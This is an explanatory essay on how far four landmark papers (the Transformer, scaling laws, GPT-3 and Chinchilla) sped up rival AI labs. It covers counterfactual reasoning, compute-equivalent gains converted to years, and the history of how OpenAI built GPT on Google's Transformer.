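# How much did the Transformer, scaling-law, GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers speed up rival AI labs?

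## What does it mean for a paper to speed up a rival?

Between 2017 and 2022, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind published four results that underlie nearly all of today's language models. The papers were free to read, and they were most useful to readers at competing laboratories. It is easier to say that the papers helped those competitors than to estimate by how many months or years, because the estimate depends on what the competitors would have done without them.

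### Language models and the four papers

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly changes the parameters, using a large body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the amount of training data is measured in tokens.

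Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. The model's score on each token in a test passage is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of those scores. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3.

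Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP: single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each training token. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Under this rule, a lab with a fixed compute budget has to halve the text it trains on if it doubles the size of its model. Two of the four papers recommend how to balance model size against the amount of text.

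The earliest of the four papers, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), proposed a new network design, the Transformer, to replace recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The Transformer works on all the positions of a passage in parallel, whereas recurrent networks go through text one step at a time. Vaswani and colleagues tested it mainly on machine translation, and their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips. At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues then measured how loss falls as models, data and compute grow, and found the pattern regular enough to predict. They therefore advised putting most extra compute into a larger model and little into more data (the Kaplan allocation).

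Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type and could take on a new task from a few examples typed into its input, with no retraining. In the last paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the advice about data. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and the same compute budget.

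| Date | Result | Paper | Publisher | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues | Google | A network built on attention alone translates better than recurrent ones and trains faster. |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | Kaplan and colleagues | OpenAI | Loss falls predictably with model size, data and compute; extra compute should go mostly into size. |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Brown and colleagues | OpenAI | A large enough model learns new tasks from a few examples in its input. |
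| March 2022 | Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind | Model size and training data should grow equally; existing large models had seen too little text. |

### Counterfactual speed-up

The counterfactual speed-up a paper gave a rival is how much sooner the rival reached some result than it would have without the paper. Suppose a lab publishes a result in January 2020 and a rival matches it in January 2022. The 24-month lag is on record. If the rival would have matched the result in July 2022 without the paper, the speed-up is six months, but the July date isn't on record. The speed-up can be longer or shorter than the lag, so neither should be used as an estimate of the other.

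"Without the paper" here means that the lab did the research but didn't publish it. But secrecy could also have affected who did the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publishing builds their reputations. If Google had kept its best work secret, it might have had fewer good researchers, and its rivals might have hired the ones who left.

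Without the paper, a rival could still reach the same result in other ways. It might discover the result independently. Ben Cottier, in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the research group Rethink Priorities, calls this multiple discovery and adds that the two discoverers have probably drawn on the same earlier work. Independent discovery is therefore most likely where that earlier work is already public. A rival may also hire someone who knows the method; Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Leaks and theft are possible too, and Cottier lists both in the wider series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. A lab that sells access to a model also lets outsiders see what the model does, and just by knowing that it can be done, a competitor learns which line of work will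 succeed.

A paper also doesn't give a rival everything it needs to reproduce the result. Copying an idea takes time and effort, as Bostrom notes, so an originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even after explaining everything. A competitor that read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 still needed the chips, the data and the engineers to build a similar model. If it lacked any of these until 2022, having the paper in 2020 may have made little difference to when it built one.

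Wide adoption of a paper does not prove that it sped rivals up by much. Joseph Priestley published his discovery of oxygen in 1775, and chemists have relied on it ever since. But Carl Wilhelm Scheele had found the gas independently and published in 1777, so without Priestley's publication chemists would have waited only about two more years. A discovery is widely adopted because it is useful, but publishing it speeds others up only by the time they would otherwise have waited for it.

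Following a paper's advice can even slow a lab down. The Chinchilla paper observed that many large models after GPT-3 were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size, in line with the scaling-law paper's recommended allocation and GPT-3's own set-up. By the Chinchilla paper's measurements, those models were too big for the amount of text they had seen. If a lab followed the scaling-law paper's advice but would otherwise have struck a better balance between model size and training text, it wasted compute, and that part of the paper slowed it down.

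Speeding up a rival is also different from advancing the frontier, the best that any lab can do at a given date. If a paper lets the third-placed lab match the leader's last model half a year sooner, the leader's advantage shrinks, but the frontier may not move at all. The frontier moves when a paper helps some lab do something new sooner, and the lab that published the paper can then benefit too. Cottier argues that even the leading developer gains a good deal from shared knowledge, since the field is too large for one lab to be first to every insight. The four papers fit this argument, since OpenAI built GPT-3 on Google's Transformer and could use the correction to its earlier scaling advice in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper.

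It is uncertain whether openness speeds up the field as a whole. Bostrom expects a freer flow of information between organisations to reduce duplicated work, but he also cites an economic model in which, under some assumptions, free sharing by one developer crowds out so much private research that growth slows. On balance, he thinks it plausible that a lab speeds up technical progress by being more open, especially about theory and better methods. This judgement doesn't include an estimate of how much faster progress would be.

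### From efficiency to time

For a paper that made training more efficient, the compute-equivalent gain is a starting point for putting a rough limit on the speed-up. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this gain as how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose one model is trained the old way with compute C, and another is trained with the same compute and the new technique and performs better. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would have needed to match the better model.

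Davidson and colleagues apply the measure to improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser. They warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one test is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) apply it to training methods themselves, which is the relevant use for the Transformer and Chinchilla.

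Compute budgets grow, so a gain in compute is also a gain in time. Imagine a rival that never learns the new method and simply waits until it can afford to match it by brute force. If budgets grow r-fold a year, then after t years the rival has rᵗ times the compute it started with, and it draws level when rᵗ equals the gain g. Taking logarithms, the wait is

t = ln(g) / ln(r) years.

Suppose a paper describes a method with a gain of 4, meaning that it reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute, and a rival's compute budget quadruples every year. With the paper, the rival reaches a certain loss this year. Without it, the rival uses the old method and reaches that loss next year, with four times the compute. The paper speeds up the rival by ln(4)/ln(4), or one year.

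Actual growth rates are close to that. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that training compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Compute for language models started from a low base and grew faster. It rose about 9.5-fold a year for notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024, though growth for the largest ones slowed to about 5-fold a year after the middle of 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also gives a rate of 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The faster training compute grows, the less time any given gain saves, because labs can sooner match it by using more compute.

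| Compute-equivalent gain | Budgets grow 4-fold a year | 5-fold | 9.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 50 | 34 months | 29 months | 21 months |

These figures are upper limits, because the rival might have reached the result another way before its budget grew. In the invented example, if the rival's own researchers would have found the method after five months, the paper saved it five months, not twelve. If a new employee would have brought the method in month three, the paper saved only three.

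The ceiling assumes that the old method could have used the extra compute, which is doubtful for the LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues stressed that a recurrent network cannot spread the work on a single training example across many processors, because each step has to wait for the one before. A count of operations leaves out this waiting time. Matching a Transformer by giving an LSTM more compute might therefore have taken much longer than the formula allows. In that case, the speed-up was limited by how long rivals would otherwise have taken to rediscover the Transformer, learn of it through a leak, or hire someone who knew about it.

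It is also unclear which gain to put into the formula. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a higher loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. The gain also depends on the baseline. They show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. The baseline for a speed-up should be whatever the rival would otherwise have used, and by about 2019 that might well have been something better than a plain LSTM.

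GPT-3 doesn't fit this scheme well. The paper describes its method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of earlier work, so there is no new technique to compare with an old one. If it sped up rivals, it probably did so by persuading them that a very large training run was worth the money. That would increase r, the growth of budgets, and barely change g.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

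Adoption records, which show who used a method and from when, are the firmest evidence available, but as the case of oxygen shows, they don't measure how much time a paper saved a rival. They can at least rule out a direct gain in time for a rival that never used the method.

Testimony from people inside the labs is better evidence of a speed-up, because they knew what their colleagues were already working on when a paper appeared. But they also have reputations and companies to protect. This gives people at a lab that borrowed a method a reason to remember that they had nearly developed it already. People at the lab that published it have a reason to remember that it helped rivals a lot, especially if their lab has since stopped publishing and wants to justify that decision.

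Hindsight makes it hard to estimate when others would have found the same idea. Once an idea has worked, it looks like the natural next step, and people forget the alternatives that looked just as natural at the time. Estimates made afterwards probably put rediscovery too early and so understate the speed-up.

Experiments on efficiency don't depend on people's memories or motives, but they do rely on extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for their comparison had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's. They fitted curves to training runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and extended them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimated efficiency gain. They also found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, and say that better tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. Their figure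 for Chinchilla assumes that labs had been following the Kaplan allocation of compute between model size and training data. Nobody knows what recipe many of the models used, so they say the figure is not causal evidence.

Cases where a lab kept its method secret are the closest thing to a real test, because rivals had to manage without the paper. But labs presumably choose to hide the methods they think others would struggle to find, so the delays in these cases may be longer than the delay from withholding an ordinary paper.

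## What did OpenAI gain from Google's Transformer paper?

In early 2017 OpenAI had about 25 employees and few results from its first year. Co-founder Greg Brockman now admits that "nothing was working" (Steven Levy, *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, Wired, 2023). Google published the Transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built the whole GPT series on it. By early 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, the direct forerunner of GPT-3.

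### How the Transformer works

An LSTM summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state, and uses each new token to update it. If the first word of a 500-token passage matters for predicting the last, the network has to carry that information through about 500 updates, any of which may degrade it.

A Transformer has no running summary. It represents the token at each position as a vector (a list of numbers), and each position can draw information directly from every other. Vaswani and colleagues call this self-attention. For every position, the network computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching. Where one position's query matches another position's key well, the first position takes in a large share of the second one's value. The whole operation fits on one line:

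Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a square table containing the dot product of every query with every key. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results; a high total means a good match.) dₖ is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax converts each row of the square table into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each entry and dividing each result by the row's new total. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the values.

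Suppose dₖ is 4, and the dot products of one position's query with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first weight would be about 0.87. Vectors with more components tend to have larger dot products, so without the division softmax would often put nearly all the weight on a single position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls, because small changes to the parameters barely affect the output.

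Google's researchers ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer, because a single average would mix up different kinds of relation between words. In their trained model, several of the eight linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. They also added a signal for each token's position, because attention alone ignores word order.

A model that writes text also needs a mask, which sets the attention weights on all later positions to zero so that the model can't look ahead. Because the training text is already known, the model can then train on a whole passage at once, predicting every token in parallel, each from the tokens before it. The trained model loses this advantage when it writes new text, because it has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

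Parallel training suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most labs use, because GPUs carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The number of steps that must run in sequence grows with the length of the passage in a recurrent layer but stays constant in a self-attention layer.

The Transformer needs less arithmetic than a recurrent network for short passages, but it can need more for long ones. For a passage of n tokens and vectors of length d, self-attention takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With vectors of length 1,000, a 500-token passage takes roughly 250 million operations with self-attention and 500 million with a recurrent layer. At 2,000 tokens, self-attention takes 4 billion and the recurrent layer 2 billion. Even then, the Transformer can finish sooner because the chip is idle for less time.

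### What Google released

"Attention Is All You Need" contained almost all the instructions needed to reproduce its model. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number of layers, the sizes of the vectors, the number of training steps and the formula for the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. They trained on standard translation datasets that other labs also used. They varied the design one part at a time and reported how much translation quality changed, so readers could see which parts mattered. Their smaller model took 12 hours to train on one machine with eight GPUs, so a lab of 25 people could afford to check the results.

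Google also released its code, a software library called tensor2tensor, so outsiders could start from it. According to a footnote in the paper, Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on the library, which replaced an earlier version, "massively accelerating our research".

A second Google paper was important for GPT. The original Transformer had two halves, an encoder that processed the sentence to be translated and a decoder that wrote the translation. GPT has only a decoder. *Who is leading in AI?*, a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, traces the decoder-only Transformer and its use as a language model to a January 2018 paper on generating Wikipedia articles by Peter Liu and colleagues at Google. The study describes combining the Transformer with language modelling as a non-trivial step. OpenAI may have taken that step independently, since it started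 experimenting with Transformers in 2017. If it didn't, some of the credit usually given to the 2017 Transformer paper belongs to the 2018 paper.

### From Amazon reviews to GPT-2

| Date | Lab | Result | Months from the Transformer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | OpenAI | LSTM trained on Amazon reviews | 2 before |
| June 2017 | Google | Transformer | 0 |
| January 2018 | Google | Decoder-only Transformer | 7 after |
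| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1 | 12 after |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 16 after |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 20 after |

OpenAI's language work started with Alec Radford, who joined in 2016. According to Levy, Radford first trained a model on 2 billion Reddit comments, and it failed. OpenAI was short of computing power, so he turned to a narrower dataset of Amazon product reviews and trained an LSTM to predict the next character. The network learned something about the meaning of the reviews just by predicting their text. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, even though the training data didn't label which ones were.

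Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted Radford to try the same thing on text from the whole internet. That would have taken years with the networks of early 2017, according to The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023). When the Transformer paper appeared, OpenAI had a goal, a training task and an encouraging small result, but it lacked a network that could train on enough text in a practical amount of time.

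OpenAI released GPT-1 a year after Google's Transformer paper, combining Google's network with its own approach of learning from raw text first. The model had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books before OpenAI refined it on question answering and school exam passages. Google's larger translation model from the year before had 213 million parameters, so unusual size doesn't explain why GPT-1 was good.

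Google released BERT four months after GPT-1. BERT learned by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, while GPT-1 used only the words that came before. This made BERT good at analysing text but poor at writing it. The Atlantic calls BERT "suppler" than GPT-1 and says it got better press. In late 2018, then, Google was at least level with OpenAI. But OpenAI was already training GPT-2 on more than 8 million web pages. After GPT-2's release, Google, Meta and others quickly began to train larger language models.

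### What people at the two labs remember

OpenAI's researchers describe the paper's effect as immediate. Sutskever told The Atlantic that he and his colleagues said "That is the thing" the next day, and that the paper gave them everything they wanted. Radford wrote to Levy that he made more progress with the Transformer in two weeks than he had "over the past two years".

Taken literally, Radford's comparison is a ratio of 52 to 1, but it can't be used as a measure of the speed-up. He had joined OpenAI only in 2016, so if he took up the Transformer soon after June 2017, the "two years" are either a loose figure or partly refer to his previous job. His two good weeks also drew on everything he had learned before them, including what didn't work. And both men were describing events from about six years earlier. (Levy's own chronology is a little off too: he places the Google preprint in "early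 2017".)

Even so, this is unusually good testimony, because neither Sutskever nor Radford plays down Google's contribution by claiming that OpenAI had nearly invented something similar. Brockman told Levy that OpenAI's strategy was to push hard on a problem and trust that "we or someone in the field" would find the missing ingredient, which comes close to saying that OpenAI was counting on other labs to publish. The story does flatter Sutskever, whom Levy describes as one of the few people who saw at the time how powerful the Transformer was.

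In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his research staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting cited in the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). Dean was announcing limits on publication, so he had a reason to make openness sound harmful to Google. He was also talking about Google's papers in general. His remark supports the view that OpenAI depended on Google's research, but it doesn't show how many months the Transformer paper saved.

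Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google until 2023, says in DesPardes' *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here’s the Inside Story*: "Without transformers I don't think we'd be here now." In this quote he credits the design but doesn't estimate how long other labs would have taken to find it.

OpenAI's founders also testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, said that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", as ABC7 News reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman had told The Atlantic much the same. Brockman testified that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). If Brockman's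 account is right, even someone with inside access could see little promise in OpenAI's early language models, and it wasn't obvious that the company should keep going even though it had the right ingredients.

### How widely other labs borrowed from Google

Cottier and colleagues studied whose ideas went into the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023. They listed 26 methods that came at least partly from companies and recorded which models used each one.

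| Company | Methods on the list | Times the ten models used them |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

None of the ten models is OpenAI's. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because too little was public about how OpenAI had built them. The count is therefore evidence that Google's ideas spread widely, to Meta, Baidu, Huawei and others, but it doesn't directly measure how much OpenAI took from Google. Some of the 55 uses also weren't by rivals, since PaLM is Google's own model and Gopher, Chinchilla and AlphaCode come from DeepMind, which had the same parent company.

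The basic Transformer design can account for at most ten of the 55, one for each model. Others come from related Google work, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Cottier and colleagues urge particular caution with these results because they chose the methods and models somewhat arbitrarily and sometimes found it hard to tell who had introduced an idea. If they had left out one OpenAI method, prompting a model with examples, Meta would have ranked above OpenAI. Google's lead is large enough that a similar change would not remove it.

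### Google had the Transformer too

Google knew about the Transformer before OpenAI did, and it had more computing power. Cottier and colleagues found that Google's labs led in the size of training runs for much of the 2010s. So although the paper may have saved OpenAI years, it can't by itself explain why OpenAI reached GPT-3 before Google built anything like it. The explanation also depends on what each company did with the design.

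Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, said that Google "messed up" by not taking the Transformer paper all that seriously and by underinvesting in scaling up compute. OpenAI "ran with it", which Brin called a very smart insight. His admission is believable because Google had both the design and the data centres, though a founder may find it easier to admit to a lack of ambition than to weaker research. Brin added that some of the people responsible, like Sutskever, had come from Google. Sutskever had left to help found OpenAI by the end of 2015, so he can't have taken the finished Transformer with him.

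OpenAI reorganised its research around scale. Adam D'Angelo, who sat on its board, told Levy that a lab had to make the Transformer bigger to benefit from it. That meant working more like an engineering organisation, with less freedom for each researcher to pursue an elegant project. D'Angelo said that OpenAI managed this and no one else did. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, thinks the commitment to scale came from the beliefs of OpenAI's leaders. In IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, she describes Sutskever as convinced that a large enough network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence, and Altman as seeing exponential scaling as the fastest path to dominance. The Transformer gave them a practical way to act on these beliefs.

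The sizes of the models fit these accounts. GPT-1 was smaller than Google's translation model, but GPT-3, which followed 23 months later, was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's largest training run grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year, while Google's grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years, or a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI's grew faster partly because OpenAI started later and had to catch up, and these figures include systems unrelated to language. But by 2023 OpenAI had passed Google, with the largest known training run in the world, for GPT-4.

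OpenAI's technical lead was smaller than ChatGPT's success in late 2022 might suggest. Google had its own chatbot by 2020 but chose not to release it. In Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a former product manager on that chatbot says Google struggled to decide how much risk to take, while a Google spokesman points to the gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. Brin said more bluntly that Google was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things".

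Google's Transformer and OpenAI's decision to scale it were each worth much less without the other, so it would be a mistake to split the credit for GPT-3 into percentages. Google's work in 2018 shows roughly what a lab got from the Transformer without a determined effort to scale it up. Before June 2017, OpenAI had the ambition to scale, but its LSTM was too slow to train on enough text. The paper is probably most of the reason OpenAI got from its Amazon reviews model to GPT-1 so quickly, but OpenAI's lead over Google by 2020 came mostly from the decision to scale.

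If OpenAI had learned of the Transformer a year later, GPT-1 would probably have come out nearly a year later. OpenAI could have collected text and built better tests in the meantime, but that would have shortened the delay only slightly, because it still needed the Transformer to build the model. The effect on GPT-3 is harder to estimate because GPT-3 needed far more money and computing power. If OpenAI couldn't have afforded such a model before 2020 anyway, GPT-3's delay could have been shorter. But Microsoft invested its first $1 billion only after GPT-2 had impressed other labs, so a later GPT-2 might have delayed that money.

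## Would others soon have found the Transformer without the paper?

If Google had kept the Transformer to itself, OpenAI would have had to wait until somebody else invented it or something about as good. That might not have taken long, because other researchers had published nearly every part of the design by June 2017, and what remained was mainly to combine the parts. But well-informed people disagree about whether the field would soon have found such a design or stalled.

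### What was already in print by June 2017

Attention was almost three years old when the Transformer paper appeared. Early neural translators used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and a second to write the translation from that vector. They translated long sentences badly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio (2014) let the second network draw on every position in the source sentence before writing each word. This raised their English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Google's translation service adopted an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with attention in 2016. Both halves of these systems were recurrent, so training still had to process each sentence one word at a time.

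Self-attention also came before the Transformer. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, 2016) introduced an LSTM that attended to its own earlier states. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Zhouhan Lin, Minwei Feng and colleagues, 2017) added self-attention on top of an LSTM and ran it several times in parallel, so that each pass could pick out a different aspect of the sentence. The Transformer's eight parallel attention operations have much the same purpose. But both earlier designs still relied on an LSTM, so they kept the slow step of processing words one at a time.

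*Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Michał Daniluk, Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) separated keys from values in a language model a few months before Google did. The title refers to the finding that the model mostly attended to about the last five words. A simpler network that reused its last few outputs did about as well. Anyone who read this in early 2017 had little reason to pursue attention for language modelling.

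*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, by Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström and colleagues (2016), removed recurrence. Its network decided whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their words, and it did well with far fewer parameters than its recurrent competitors. But it only had to choose between three labels, and the basic version ignored word order. The paper also came from Google, and Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both it and the Transformer paper, so it is better evidence of how Google developed the Transformer than of how close anyone else was to finding it.

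The outside group closest to the Transformer was at Facebook. In May 2017, five weeks before the Transformer paper, Jonas Gehring, Michael Auli and colleagues published *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. A convolutional network computes each position's new vector from a small window of neighbours, so it can process all positions of a training sentence at once. Like the Transformer, Facebook's translator had a signal for word position, and every layer of its decoder attended to the source sentence. It beat Google's LSTM translator and ran much faster. It lacked self-attention, so distant words in the same sentence could only influence each other through a stack of layers, each of which extended the window by a few words.

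| Work | Self-attention | No recurrence | Uses word order | Predicts or writes text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues (2016) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parikh and colleagues (2016) | In a variant | Yes | In a variant | No |
| Daniluk and colleagues (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
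| Gehring and colleagues (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the earlier designs in the table differ from the Transformer in only one of the listed properties. But the table makes the last step look easier than it was, because it lists only the properties that turned out to matter. Nobody had that list in 2017, and a researcher at Facebook could reasonably have spent the next year improving convolutions.

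### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the missing alternative

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether AI advances mostly through many small steps or through a few big ideas. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the Transformer hadn't done so in the year it came out. Christiano read its translation results as a gain of about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French, and conceded that this was evidence against his view.

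Neither factor is reliable, because the gain can look modest or enormous depending on which systems one compares. On English to German, Google's smaller Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Facebook's convolutional network scored 25.2 with three times as much compute, and an ensemble of Facebook's networks, which pooled their predictions, scored 26.4 with 23 times as much. On English to French, Facebook's single network beat the smaller Transformer but used 45 times the compute. The larger Transformer beat Facebook's network with about a seventh of its compute. Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the other systems' compute from their training times and chips.

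Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what would have happened without the Transformer. Christiano summed up its intellectual history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention", which makes it sound like one more step in work that many people were already doing. Yudkowsky thought the older designs would probably have stopped improving, or not worked at all, at the size of GPT-1.

The writer Gwern Branwen went further than Yudkowsky, arguing that "we know what would've happened without Transformers: nothing." LSTM language models had rarely exceeded 100 million parameters, and he imagined OpenAI spending $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seeing it fail, and the field plateauing. Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual, since it depends on what other researchers would have done instead. Attention with LSTMs was already popular by 2017, and he asked whether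 Branwen's alternative history left out attention too, or whether attention was widespread in it but nobody thought of self-attention.

Christiano is right about the method. Few people built giant recurrent networks after 2017 because a better design was free to copy, so the scarcity of such networks is weak evidence about what would have happened without the Transformer. Branwen has himself proposed a tutorial, *You Could've Invented Transformers*, which would derive the design step by step from the simplest language models. Such a derivation shows that others could have invented the Transformer, but not that anyone would have done so by 2018.

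Later results on translation also favour Christiano's view. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Mia Xu Chen, Orhan Firat and colleagues at Google rebuilt the LSTM translator with attention, added several techniques from the Transformer, and got slightly better results than the Transformer did. Perhaps translation would have progressed nearly as fast without the Transformer.

An LSTM was a much poorer substitute for the Transformer in GPT than the translation scores suggest, because GPT depends on long passages and translation systems mostly handle single sentences. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTM language models predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did. After roughly a hundred tokens, the LSTMs stopped benefiting from more context, while the Transformers kept improving.

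### How large the advantage was

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to measure the Transformer's advantage by fitting statistical models to the results of 231 language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They credited the Transformer with the equivalent of almost two years of this progress.

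Two years of progress at a doubling every eight months is three doublings, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. But Gundlach and colleagues cite the same research for a gain of 60 from the Transformer, which would be nearly four years of progress at that pace. Ho and colleagues warn that their model can't reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations, so it would be unwise to rely on either number.

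Measuring the Transformer's effect in years of algorithmic progress may understate it, as Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, a field that only builds larger Transformers will still seem to be improving its algorithms when measured against LSTMs. A "year of algorithmic progress" may then already include part of the Transformer's effect. Byrnes says he isn't an expert on the subject.

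Gundlach and colleagues tested that directly. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. To the best results at each level of compute they fitted a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + A / Cᵅ

L is the loss and C the training compute. The constant 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

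This small difference compounds. To match the improvement that a Transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much (10 to the power 0.093/0.067). The gap therefore widens by a factor of about 2.4 whenever the Transformer's compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and a gap of 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 gave a gap of about 77.

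Their modern Transformer had refinements that Google's original lacked. When they undid four of these refinements, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33 at the higher loss, and the curve kept nearly the same slope. Most of the advantage was therefore already in the design that Google published.

The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the paper helped rich labs more than poor ones. A lab with a hundred times another's compute gets about six times the gain from using Transformers, although both can read the paper for free. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have benefited most from better algorithms. Because the design looks useful in small experiments but far more important in large ones, Google's best-funded competitors were also the most likely to recognize its value if they rediscovered it.

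### What a factor of 77 means in years

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable AI models. A rival that stuck to LSTMs and relied on bigger budgets would have needed

ln(77) / ln(4.1) ≈ 3.1 years

to catch up with a Transformer trained at the 2017 scale. At the smaller scale where the gap was 7.9, the same calculation gives about a year and a half. The estimate for 2017 is less fragile than it looks, because time depends on the logarithm of the gain. A gain twice as large would add only six months. An earlier version of the study put the 2017 gap at 91, and switching to that figure adds about six weeks.

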